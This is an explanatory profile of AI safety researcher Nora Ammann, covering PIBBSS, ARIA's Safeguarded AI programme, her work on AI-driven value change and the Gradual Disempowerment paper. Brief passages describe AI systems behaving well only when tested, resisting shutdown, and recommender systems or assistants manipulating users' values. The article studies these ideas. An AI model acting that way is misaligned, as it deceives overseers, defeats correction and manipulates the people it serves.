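# Nora Ammann: from complex-systems research to PIBBSS and the Safeguarded AI programme

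## Academic background and the route into AI alignment

Nora Ammann is an AI safety researcher and research organiser at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research. She directs its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which funds tools for formal verification. Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that software, a chip or a control system meets a stated specification. She came to ARIA from PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation she co-founded in 2021 to bring ideas from other sciences into AI safety research.

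Most of Ammann's work concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend or value. The staff biography in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives her background as complex systems, the philosophy of science, political theory and AI. Complex systems, such as ecosystems or economies, have many interacting parts, and their overall behaviour is hard to predict from those parts. A biologist can know each species in a lake well and still fail to foresee the collapse of its fish stocks. Philosophy of science studies how scientists come to know things, including what counts as evidence, when to trust a simplified model, and how far a finding about one kind of thing applies to another. The last question matters a good deal to Ammann because she wants to learn about AI from brains, cells and markets. Political theory deals with questions such as what makes an institution just.

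### Positions and collaborators

Some of her posts have no dates on record. In rough order, they are:

- Research Manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford. MATS's *Nora Ammann*, her profile at a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the post without dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilisation, and it closed in 2024, so she held the job no later than that.
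- Co-founder and director of PIBBSS, 2021 to mid-2024. She announced her departure in *New executive team and board PIBBSS* and took a seat on the board.
- Research affiliate of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. She held this post while she was running PIBBSS, and her current MATS profile puts it in the past.
- Technical Specialist on Safeguarded AI at ARIA, from 2024. Institute for Progress' *Nora Ammann* gives her that title beside a piece of 11 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute still used it in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, a podcast episode of 7 January 2026.
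- Programme Director of Safeguarded AI, by May 2026.

Her biographies list her fields but not her degrees, universities or years of study. *Nora Ammann*, an older profile from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, has the most detail on her interests. These include a naturalistic theory of value (an account of what valuing is that is consistent with the natural sciences), the overlap between governance and technical alignment work, and the peculiar difficulty of studying alignment scientifically. None of these profiles describes how she came to AI alignment.

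Most of the earlier records of Ammann's work come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In February 2021 she and Konrad Seifert gave a talk to the effective altruism group at University College London. They turned it into an essay, *The role of tribes in achieving lasting impact*, about how small groups build trust and work together. They say they drew largely on their own experience of community building in the movement. In July 2022 Ammann added a note that she no longer fully endorsed the essay. A reader who commented on it remembered a workshop on group rationality that Ammann had co-organised under the name Epistea. This was probably the week-long event that Epistea held near Prague in the summer of 2019, though the announcement doesn't name the organisers. On 15 March 2021 Ammann wrote a forum note about patient longtermism,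 roughly the idea that money may do more good if it is invested now and spent much later. The note does not mention AI, but by July of that year she was writing about alignment directly.

Three of her collaborators appear repeatedly below. Tushant Jha, who goes by TJ, ran the first PIBBSS summer fellowship with her in 2022, according to a hiring notice Ammann later posted. That is the earliest dated joint work. Jan Kulveit is an alignment researcher with whom she went on to write papers. She was already citing his work in July 2021, but when they began working together is not documented. David Dalrymple, usually called davidad, is a software engineer who, by ARIA's account, had spent five years developing a plan to guarantee the reliability of AI mathematically. Before that he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. He was the first Programme Director of Safeguarded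 AI, and Ammann wrote that she had not considered leaving PIBBSS until he encouraged her to apply. She joined ARIA to work under him.

### Domain scanning and epistemic translation

On 12 July 2021 Ammann posted three short notes on the Effective Altruism Forum about how one field can learn from another. They are collected in *nora's Quick takes* (2021). One defines two activities, one argues that researchers do too little of them, and one lists fields that AI alignment might learn from.

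Domain scanning means searching other fields for insights, concepts or methods that bear on a problem in one's own. The field searched is the source domain, and the field or problem that needs help is the target domain. Ammann had in mind a search for a few promising spots rather than a complete survey, which would be hopeless.

Ammann thought this was worthwhile because most people skip an early step in research. Before working out the details of a problem, a researcher has to decide what sort of problem it is and what sort of model suits it. *Domain scanning and epistemic translation*, the note with the definitions, calls this step model selection. In practice, she thought, most people instead start with a way of seeing the problem that they inherit from their field.

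She illustrated this with economics. An economist studying growth may choose between an exogenous model, in which technical progress arrives from outside the model, and an endogenous one, in which it results from things inside the model such as spending on research. Both normally belong to neoclassical economics, which assumes that agents are rational and alike and that the economy is in equilibrium, so an economist can choose carefully between them without ever asking whether to accept those assumptions. Complexity economics drops them. Its focus on systems out of equilibrium came from physics, and its view of agents as differing from one another and reasoning imperfectly came from psychology and the study of organisations. In Ammann's account, economists found new basic assumptions by looking outside economics.

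The example shows that a field can rest on assumptions its members seldom examine, and that tools from other fields can help them question those assumptions. It does not show whether complexity economics explains growth any better, and Ammann offered no comparison. She said that an economist who works in the neoclassical way is not necessarily making a mistake. But she also claimed that research within an established paradigm can only make incremental progress, which seems too strong. Endogenous growth theory, one of the two options in her example, looks like a counterexample, because economists built it with largely neoclassical tools and it considerably changed how the discipline explains technical progress.

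The argument is stronger when she applies it to young fields. She described AI safety as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on how to frame their problem. Trying several framings risks less in such a field, and settling early on a bad one could set the field back. She also did not count a new field's disorder against it, reasoning that outcomes vary more in such fields, so the best outcomes are better. This reasoning holds only if researchers can recognise the failures and drop them, and she did say that an emerging paradigm has to be judged on more than its variance.

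Ammann used the term "epistemic translation" for the work of understanding a body of knowledge, identifying what in it matters for a target problem, and putting that into a form the target field can use. This work is needed because people may be unable to use a relevant idea even after it has been found. She thought a good translation gives the receiving field concepts it did not have, rather than only swapping one vocabulary for another. She compared this to viewing a cube, where a person can see only some faces at a time and must combine several views to grasp the whole. She cited Kulveit's "box inversion hypothesis" as an example of epistemic translation within AI alignment.

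She thought the main obstacle to translating between technical and non-technical fields was formalisation. A computer scientist may know that philosophers have argued about justice for centuries, but cannot use any of that work in a program or a proof until someone expresses the relevant notion mathematically. She believed that almost nobody was funding people to produce such formal versions systematically. She placed a third activity, prospecting, between scanning and translating. Someone who prospects does a little of both to tell a research community whether a source domain deserves more attention.

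Ammann explained why researchers were not already doing this by comparing research to an inefficient market. It is safer for an individual researcher to work on topics that colleagues already find interesting than to explore an unfamiliar field that may yield nothing. What colleagues find interesting depends partly on merit and partly on history. Markets also work badly when buyers cannot specify what they want, and nobody can request an unknown insight from an unknown discipline. Academic departments are also so separate that talking across them takes effort, which she likened to a transaction cost. She made the same criticism of effective altruism. There were some good reasons for what was on its reading list, such as the direct relevance of economics to doing good efficiently, and some poor ones, such as its founders' tastes and the partly arbitrary borders between disciplines.

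The market comparison explains why there might be little interdisciplinary work, but it does not show that there is too little, because a topic can also be neglected when most attempts at it fail. Ammann conceded much of this. She wrote that the value of interdisciplinary research depends on the researcher's ability to tell which outside knowledge is relevant and on the community's ability to catch errors. Errors are hard to catch when few people know both fields. One failure she named is citogenesis, in which a dubious claim comes to look well founded because writers keep citing one another for it. She pointed to earlier attempts to get around the incentives, including the Santa Fe Institute, which does not organise itself by discipline; the American ARPA agencies; and cybernetics, the study of control and regulation in machines and living things. She thought somebody should find out how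 well these had worked, but said she had no time to do it herself.

David Manheim replied eight days later with another case, the RAND Corporation. He thought, while admitting his bias, that RAND's approach worked because its staff set out to solve specific problems and used whatever tools helped. He also thought cybernetics was instructive as a less successful case. Narrower disciplines took over the parts that succeeded, and cybernetics largely faded as a field of its own. Manheim's reply is a useful correction to Ammann's account, which covers where to look for ideas in more detail than how to tell whether an imported idea has solved a problem.

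Her list of source fields for alignment has ten entries, and she acknowledged that it leaned towards subjects she happened to have come across. It includes evolutionary biology because that field studies how an environment shapes the agents within it, which may resemble how training shapes an AI system. She wanted management theory and institutional economics to provide accounts of delegation and of where one agent ends and another begins. Political theory could offer work on social choice, or how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, though here again she thought formalisation was the crux. The other entries are linguistics and the philosophy of language, cognitive science and neuroscience, information theory, cybernetics, complex systems, heterodox economics and political economy. She had concrete questions for some fields, but said that for others she was only gesturing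 at the possibility that something might be there.

An undated note in *Nora Ammann's shortform* also shows what such a transfer might look like. People coordinate through language on an enormous scale without any proof that a word means the same thing to each of them, yet language is reliable enough to be useful. Ammann suggested that researchers could study it as a working example of what she called pragmatically reliable alignment, including how it tends to fail. She also raised the obvious objection that powerful AI systems may exert so much optimisation pressure that "reliable enough" will not suffice, and left the question open. Her present job fits the objection better, since Safeguarded AI exists to produce proofs.

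### A three-premise case for concern

Ammann gave her plainest statement of why AI is worrying in The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. The episode is undated, but it followed a grant round in autumn 2023 and she was still directing PIBBSS. She called her framing pragmatic, even deflationary, and did not offer it as the authoritative one. It has three premises:

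1. AI systems are becoming more capable, and better at acting in complicated environments.
2. People are using them in ways that give them increasingly consequential decisions.
3. Nobody has worked out how to make them do what is wanted reliably. Sometimes they do it and sometimes they don't.

The worry is about unreliable systems making important decisions. An unreliable system that decides nothing important can do only limited damage, and a reliable one could perhaps be trusted with a good deal of responsibility. The argument does not assume that machines will be conscious or hostile, or that one of them will suddenly take over, so people who find those ideas far-fetched can still accept it.

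The second premise is probably the easiest to attack. Someone could accept the other two and reply that institutions will hold back important decisions until the systems have proved themselves, much as regulators do with new aircraft. In the interview, Ammann said only that institutions tend to do the opposite, and she gave no figures. The argument also does not cover how bad or how likely the results would be. The third premise ignores whose wishes the system serves. A system that reliably does what its owner wants may still be bad for everybody else. Ammann's interest in where governance meets technical alignment suggests that she does not regard reliability as the whole problem, but the short version of the argument leaves this out.

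Labenz then raised the common complaint that all this is speculation about systems nobody has built. Ammann agreed that their absence made research difficult. She called this the problem of epistemic access and said it was the main motivation for PIBBSS.

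## Founding and directing PIBBSS

### Three substitutes for future AI

In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann argued that the usual methods of science and engineering do not work well for the AI systems that worry her most. Scientists normally test a prediction against the thing they are studying and revise their ideas if it fails, while engineers build a version, watch it break and build another. The AI systems she worries about do not exist yet, and if they turn out to be very powerful, trial and error would be a dangerous way to learn about them.

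Ammann worked out the assumptions behind PIBBSS in a series of essays, *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*. Future AI does not exist yet, so researchers have to study something else and reason from it to future AI, which assumes that the two have something in common. Ammann sorts alignment research by what it studies in place of future AI.

Most technical safety research is what she calls tinkering, meaning experiments on current machine-learning systems to find out how they go wrong and how to fix them. It assumes that future systems will be similar enough for the findings to still apply. But a method that stops today's chatbots deceiving their users could fail on a much more capable successor if designers switch to a different kind of system, or if greater capability changes how a system behaves. A model that can recognise a test, for example, might behave well only during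 tests.

Idealisation studies what a perfectly rational agent would do, using tools from decision theory, formal epistemology and economics. It produced the well-known argument that an agent with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. The approach assumes either that very capable systems will come close to the ideal, or that the ideal is a good first sketch to make more realistic later. It fails if real systems depart from the ideal in ways that matter, and a theorist with no data may not notice. Labenz recalled that people used to expect hyper-rational machines, and remarked that language models had not turned out that way.

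PIBBSS promotes a third approach, which Ammann calls intelligence-in-the-wild. Its researchers study brains, cells, ecosystems and economies, which they can observe now. They assume that intelligent behaviour follows some of the same principles in all systems, whatever their material or size. Ammann's argument holds even if this is only partly true, and she thinks researchers can also learn from cases where a comparison fails.

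One of her examples is cancer. The cells in a body mostly serve the whole organism, but a cancerous cell stops responding to the rest of the body and multiplies at its expense. Biologists can study how the body controls its cells and how that control fails, and alignment researchers can ask whether anything similar applies to an AI system whose parts come to pursue their own goals. The comparison could easily mislead them, because cells in one body share nearly all their genes, and the parts of an AI system may lack anything that favors cooperation in the same way.

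Labenz said that analogies about AI confused him more often than they helped, and asked how he could tell which ones to believe. Ammann replied that no single analogy is true and that people should be suspicious of all of them. She looks for features that appear from several perspectives, and trusts those more than features that appear from only one. She also distinguishes loose comparisons, which can only supply hypotheses, from mathematical models precise enough to help test them.

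This is a reasonable answer if the perspectives are independent. Suppose each of three perspectives has a 30% chance of wrongly suggesting some feature. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together less than 3% of the time. If they share a mistaken assumption, all three could be wrong together close to 30% of the time. Ammann specified that independence matters, but it is hard to establish here. Game theory and much of economics both assume rational agents, and brains, cells and ecosystems are all products of evolution, unlike AI systems.

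Ammann also borrowed a test for analogies from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. An analogy is usable when two systems do the same job and a researcher can explain how they do it while ignoring most of what is inside them. For example, electricity obeys the same equations whether it comes from a coal plant or a nuclear one. Ammann thinks intelligent behaviour is similar, but that premise is disputed, and nobody yet has equations for intelligence like the ones physicists already had for electricity.

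### The founding and the first grant

PIBBSS began with a summer fellowship to bring people into this kind of work. Its first call for applications, with a deadline in January 2022, listed ten fields, from evolutionary biology and neuroscience to legal theory and media studies. Fellows would spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project that connected their field to AI safety, with an experienced alignment researcher as mentor. The fellowship's partners were Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study in Prague and two groups, one Swiss and one at Stanford, that work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

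TJ, who ran the first fellowship with Ammann, did much to shape its intellectual content. The two asked mentors which interdisciplinary questions interested them most and used the answers to map six research areas, including social and economic coordination and the interpretation of minds. TJ also discussed and improved many of the ideas in Ammann's essays, and later developed the reading groups for the 2023 fellows.

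PIBBSS's first funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, which gave $305,000 through EA Switzerland. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a report on the fund's grants from late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues attributed the decision mainly to the quality of the mentors who wanted to take part. They worried most that fellows with little background in AI safety might leave the field after the summer, but they funded the programme anyway, partly to find out whether this would happen.

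### The 2022 fellowship

Ammann and TJ described the first summer in a PIBBSS retrospective. Of 121 applicants, about 60 received a work task, about 40 were interviewed, and 20 became fellows. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. Two were economists. Only four fellows had technical exposure to AI risk, and six had almost no exposure of any kind.

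Before the summer, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. Each then worked with one of 14 mentors for 12 weeks, on a stipend of $3,000 a month plus help with travel and accommodation. The organisers held weekly check-ins and a fortnightly speaker series, and fellows could work from a shared office in Prague. The opening retreat, outside Oxford, included introductions to information theory and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), and sessions on telling good analogies from bad ones. At a second retreat, near Prague, fellows presented their work and practised finding the exact point on which two scientists disagree. One such disagreement was about whether representations play a different role in human thought than they do in cells.

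The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They thought the programme had significantly changed what 12 fellows went on to do, mostly because those fellows had known little about AI risk beforehand. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those said it was better.

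These assessments come from the organisers and participants themselves, and there was no comparison group. Ten of the 14 mentors answered the survey, and eight of them replied favourably. The claim that 12 fellows changed course depends on a guess about what they would have done otherwise. PIBBSS could have roughly checked this by following up with the 20 or so people it interviewed who did not join.

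A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the retrospective had no links to the projects it praised. Ammann, who posts there as nora, replied that evaluating individual projects was outside the scope of the post. Much of the work was still unpublished. Some fellows were continuing their projects or had submitted papers, others were checking whether publication might be harmful, and some projects served mainly to inform a mentor's own research. She preferred to let fellows and mentors decide how to publish, and offered to discuss a more detailed report with any project evaluator, subject to limits on sharing information. These are fair reasons to keep an individual project private, but they left outsiders with little way to check the figure of 6 to 10.

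According to the retrospective, slightly more than half of the projects dealt with the theory of agency, complex systems or the nature of minds, and about half of those went well. Fellows found these subjects easier because philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists already ask similar questions in similar words. Projects that tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to modern machine learning had more uneven results, and mentors were less enthusiastic about them. The ones that succeeded mostly had fellows who already knew some machine learning.

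That pattern raises a difficulty for the theory behind PIBBSS. Fellows transferred ideas most easily when the two fields were already close, but the organisers acknowledged that progress in those areas would affect AI safety mostly indirectly. In the areas where the practical benefit might be greatest, fellows had to invent much of the vocabulary themselves.

### What changed in 2023

Ammann and TJ thought the main failure of the first year was that too little of the research was written up for others to read. They blamed this partly on academic incentives, since fellows with university careers tended to aim for formal papers, which take longer to reach other researchers than forum posts. The machine learning teaching had also been too weak, people with little research experience had struggled, and few legal, political or social theorists had applied.

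The 2023 fellowship took 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most mentors had one fellow and some had two, while a handful of fellows whom the organisers trusted to work independently had no mentor. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran it together, described three changes in their retrospective:

- Fellows wrote project reports at the start, middle and end of the summer. In these they stated their goal, their plan, why the work might matter and how it might fail.
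- The programme closed with a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. It gave fellows a deadline and put many of the projects where outsiders could examine them.
- Everyone spent the second half of the summer in Prague, in a six-week residency with an office and accommodation. In 2022 this had been optional.

The reports and the symposium were meant to fix the lack of readable output, and they seem to have worked. The retrospective lists all 18 fellows' projects, many with documents attached, and only one fellow submitted no written work. The organisers also chose fellows with about three more years of research experience on average, and a typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or had one. They were less successful with the social sciences, and most of the work still drew on biology, neuroscience and physics.

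Fellows and mentors were again enthusiastic, and again there was no comparison group, but some of their comments are specific enough to be useful. One mentor reported learning a theorem that a fellow had proved about when an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. One fellow had learned that methods from computational neuroscience cannot simply be applied to AI, and that some may be useless there.

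Several 2023 fellows used ideas from ecology and evolution to study groups of interacting language models. Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that they had trouble with the most basic choices. Animals compete for space and food, but the equivalent for programs that exchange text is not obvious. She thought the subject clearly needed research, but she had not yet seen an experiment on it that changed her mind about much.

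### Gabriel Weil's tort-law project

The organisers' first highlight from 2023 was the work of Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law whom the fellowship helped move into AI safety. His project became a published paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law allows people who suffer harm to sue whoever caused it.

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant was careless. Weil proposed strict liability for AI companies, which would make a company pay for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful. But strict liability alone would not be enough to deter a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one and no insurer could cover it. Weil therefore added punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's actual loss. A court could impose them after a smaller accident to charge the company for the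 larger disaster it had risked.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with £10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £10 million, but the company can ignore it because nobody could collect that much afterwards. Suppose the system also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident that ends in court. If the court adds £100 million to the award, the company's expected payment rises by £10 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

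The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. It would face the same problem of epistemic access when weighing the evidence.

Weil's project is a good example of what Ammann hoped for when she recruited outside computer science: he used well-developed tools from another discipline to produce a concrete proposal. The project is much weaker evidence that natural and artificial intelligence share principles, because Weil applied a legal remedy to companies and did not infer anything about AI from the behaviour of a natural system. A programme that simply recruited good academics from neglected fields might have produced the same paper.

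### Research affiliates and the gap between theory and practice

In late 2023 PIBBSS advertised full-time posts for research affiliates, paying $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to a year or longer. Affiliates needed a strong prior understanding of AI risk and a research plan of their own. They received regular advice, wrote quarterly reports and attended quarterly retreats. The first affiliates started in January 2024. In a notice that month, PIBBSS said it was hosting five affiliates and named davidad, who later became Ammann's boss at ARIA, among the past mentors of its fellows.

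In September 2024 Ryan Kidd, of the training programme MATS, explained his $25,000 donation to PIBBSS in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He praised the organisation for helping experienced academics from other fields repurpose their skills and named Weil's work as one of three highlights, though he admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research. His main reservation was that PIBBSS might be drifting towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, when the field needed a home for "weird ideas".

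Ammann, who had left the directorship by then, replied that after two years she had not been entirely happy with the research PIBBSS produced. She had watched many intriguing theories lead nowhere because nothing forced researchers to make a testable prediction. She still wanted ambitious theory, but with regular checks against real systems. For the fellowship, she favoured giving about 10–15% of places to people doing experimental machine learning, and would start to worry if the share rose above 20%.

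Her best example of the new approach was the support PIBBSS gave to Adam Shai and his collaborators. They studied the internal workings of language models using computational mechanics, a branch of physics about what a system must remember of the past to predict the future. Their theory made predictions about models that anyone could inspect. Ammann noted that their ideas were already fairly mature, so PIBBSS can claim only part of the credit.

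Lucas Teixeira, who had taken over the research side of PIBBSS, made a related argument to Kidd. He wrote that today's AI systems are probably closer to the ones that worry people than any cell or market is, but that they are still proxies and researchers go wrong when they forget it. This argument brings tinkering and intelligence-in-the-wild much closer together. PIBBSS began as an alternative to experiments on current models, but within three years its leaders wanted to use those experiments to check their theories.

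### The handover and the organisation since

On 1 July 2024, *New Executive Team & Board* announced that Ammann was handing PIBBSS over to two colleagues. Teixeira, who had joined as research manager about eight months earlier, took charge of research. Nešić, who had run operations for about two years, continued to do so. Ammann joined a new board with Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Weil, who had been a fellow the previous summer.

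The fellowship moved to London that summer under a dedicated director, Clem von Stengel, and fellows now spent all three months together. PIBBSS cancelled the closing retreat for lack of money. Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome 7 out of 10 or higher. More projects than before dealt with current AI systems. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied a common tool for breaking a model's activity into separate features, and found that the features tend to occur together in patterns rather than independently.

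By the start of 2026 the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but kept the old name for the fellowship. The 2026 summer cohort received $4,000 a month and worked in London with mentors from AI safety. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for research on the mathematical foundations of interpretability.

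Principles of Intelligence now employs researchers as well as hosting visitors. In a hiring notice from early 2026, it described an in-house division for "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, which means working out step by step how a network computes its answers. The division wanted staff to reverse-engineer current systems and to design networks that are easier to understand from the start. The organisation also sought a research manager for the fellowship and a related one run with Iliad.

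Kidd's prediction was about half right, because the in-house research is firmly in interpretability but the fellowship still recruits widely. PIBBSS scheduled its first winter fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, for about 20 researchers, and invited applicants from mathematics, ecology, political theory and the humanities. By then it counted more than 73 alumni, some of them at Anthropic, Google, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Long-Term Future Fund had worried in 2021 that fellows would leave the field. These destinations suggest a good number stayed, but PIBBSS has published no retention rate.

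Ammann now also mentors at MATS, where her stream comes under "Founding and Field-Building". It focuses on AI assurance, which she describes as building the technical means for outsiders to verify claims about an AI system's behaviour and the chips and software it runs on. The stream also covers how parties with different interests could coordinate around such claims. This is closer to her work at ARIA than to the early PIBBSS fellowship's work on cells and ecosystems. According to Kidd in 2024, MATS chooses participants to suit mentors' preferences rather than for their own research ideas, whereas PIBBSS brought in fellows for their knowledge of other fields.

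## Research on complex systems, changing values and human influence

### Systems and maps

While running PIBBSS, Ammann did research with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), which Jan Kulveit leads at Charles University. ACS mainly studies what happens when many people and AI systems interact, rather than whether one AI system obeys one person. Like PIBBSS, the group faces the problem of epistemic access.

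Kulveit, Ammann and their colleagues describe this problem using two imaginary spaces. The space of systems contains every possible intelligent system. People, ant colonies, governments and today's chatbots take up small parts of it, and dangerous future AI would be somewhere else in it, though nobody knows where. The space of maps contains the theories and models people use to think about these systems, such as game theory or evolutionary biology. Each map fits some regions of the space of systems better than others. Much of alignment research consists of taking a map made for one region and applying it to another, where researchers hope future AI will be.

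This way of talking helps to locate disagreements. Two researchers who disagree about whether an AI system would resist being switched off may be using different maps, or the same map but disagree about whether it covers that system. Kulveit, Ammann and their colleagues thought very general maps were a good bet because they are the most likely to cover dangerous AI, whatever kind of system it turns out to be. They also wanted maps that cover people and human groups, since aligning AI means relating it to them. But a theory that applies to both ants and parliaments may not describe either very precisely.

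*Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023) is a December debate about the value of this research between Ammann and Oliver Habryka, who had co-written the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its first grant to PIBBSS. Habryka suspected that complex systems thinking was usually a trap. He had spent a lot of time on work from the Santa Fe Institute and concluded that some of it had no real content. He also thought that research communities make progress when they share a way of settling disputes, such as experiment or proof, and that interdisciplinary work often lacks one. He thought PIBBSS overvalued intellectual diversity compared with general ability, and supported this by saying that winning Nobel prizes in two fields is not that rare. Only Marie Curie has won them in two sciences, and Habryka later agreed that his sentence was misleading, though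 he pointed out that one such winner is still far more than chance would produce.

Ammann agreed that some work labelled complex-systems research was hollow. She argued that the better work does share methods, which come from physics, network science and the mathematics of systems that change over time. Most fields are named after what they study, but this one is defined by its methods, which researchers apply to cells, markets or anything else they fit. She also thought the field was better at noticing causes outside the thing under study. A researcher who holds the environment fixed and varies only what is inside a system will find only internal causes. For example, someone who tested stock-trading programs one at a time could never discover a crash that they cause together.

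One reader proposed a fairer test than either of them had offered, which was to model the same problem with complex systems methods and with competing methods and see which gave better answers. The only reply under the December 2023 post that took this up for AI risk welcomed the idea but cited only work that might be in progress. Without such comparisons, the case for the field rests largely on judgement about which past work was good.

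### When AI changes what people want

Ammann begins the argument about value change by noting that what people want can change, and that AI may help change it, which complicates alignment. A system could satisfy its users completely by teaching them to want whatever it already provides.

Ammann posted the argument as a series of essays in October 2023. She had adapted them from academic work, and thanked her thesis supervisor, the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. She also presented a version, titled *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

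Her first premise is that people's values really change. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after rethinking the moral status of animals has replaced one value with another. People can also add a value without losing any, or refine one they have. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things might decide that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann counts these as real changes only if they could have gone differently. She finds it implausible that children already have all their adult values in a latent form and that growing up merely reveals them. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that the best way to prevent violence is a state with a monopoly on force.

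Ammann puts most weight on the fact that no one's picture of the world is complete. People sometimes meet situations they had never imagined and had no concept for, so they can't already have held a view about them. To judge such a situation, they have to form a new value.

A reader objected that only instrumental values change, meaning things wanted for the sake of something else, and that people should want to keep their most basic values fixed. Ammann had discussed a similar objection. Someone who likes chocolate may lose interest in a yellow box on learning that it has no chocolate in it, and nobody would call this a deep change of values. But she noted that a critic can explain any change this way by supposing a deeper value behind it, such as pleasure, and a theory that can accommodate every change doesn't explain much. This seems right as an answer to the claim that basic values never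 change, but it doesn't settle whether people should want them to change.

The second premise is that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, depending on how the change happened rather than whether the new value is good. Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for several weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa. Ammann suggests the difference lies in how far each of them directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley, who becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps offering videos about jazz, is somewhere in between.

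Ammann offered this test only as a starting point. It doesn't easily explain why most people consider much of a child's upbringing legitimate, even though children direct very little of it. She named parenting and education as cases she wanted to examine next. A reader suggested that a change might also be acceptable if the person would endorse it later, even if they couldn't have stopped halfway, and compared this to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal but doubted that anyone could know what a wiser future self would endorse. She kept the stricter rule and accepted that it would sometimes forbid good changes, and that it would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

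The third premise is that AI systems can influence how people's values change. Ammann thought this was fairly obvious, since friends, schools and advertisers already have this influence, and AI increasingly chooses what people read and advises them on what to do. She did not estimate how large the effect is. She concluded from the three premises that AI developers have to avoid both causing illegitimate value changes and preventing legitimate ones.

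Ammann's example of the first risk is recommender systems. A company that wants to predict what people will watch can learn their tastes, or it can shift their tastes towards something easier to predict. If a user chooses jazz 60% of the time, a system that always predicts jazz will be right 60% of the time. If it then promotes jazz so heavily that the user chooses it 90% of the time, the same prediction will be right 90% of the time, even though the system has learned nothing new about the user. Ammann drew on work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who had proposed a measure of how far a company can steer the people whose behaviour it predicts. She worried that personal AI assistants would shift people's tastes in this way across much more of life, perhaps by narrowing someone's taste in food until they always ask for burgers and fries.

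A researcher who had worked on preference shifts in recommender systems replied that these systems do not necessarily make people more predictable. Most current systems pick the item a user is most likely to click on now. Clickbait can get that click while making the user harder to predict later. Tastes may still become more alike, but only as a side effect. The researcher was more worried about systems that plan ahead, because changing users could be an effective way for them to reach their goals. Ammann largely agreed. She said she should have made clear that the pressure towards predictability comes from the prediction method combined with a business that profits from predictable customers. She added that whether an influence counts as a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary of the optimising system. An economy full of AI systems might steer people's values quite effectively,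 even if no single system was optimising for that.

Ammann's account of the second risk, preventing legitimate change, builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on what happens when people replace a rich value with a simple measure. The measure directs their attention, so they stop noticing what it leaves out and have no way to discover that it was a poor measure. In Ammann's example, a person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should have been looking for something else. An AI system that scores applications against fixed criteria will be better at finding people who meet them and at discarding everyone else. If the firm relies on the system, its idea of a good employee may never improve. Ammann accepted that explicit measures are often useful, as grades are for comparing students across subjects. She also thought AI might help people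 develop their values, but considered exploitation the more immediate danger.

### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, while at ARIA, Ammann published a paper with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud about how an economy full of AI could drift away from what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system plotting to take over.

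"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people imperfectly but far better than they might. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that none of them can function without people. Ammann and her co-authors think the second reason is more important than it looks, because nobody has seen how these systems behave when they don't need people.

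US consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Coffee reaches the shops because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers can buy it because most of them earn money too. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, including the jobs they would otherwise move to. Wages would then shrink, and people would have less power as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, since a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose to one that did not. People's expectations could speed it up, because they have less reason to train for work they think AI will soon do.

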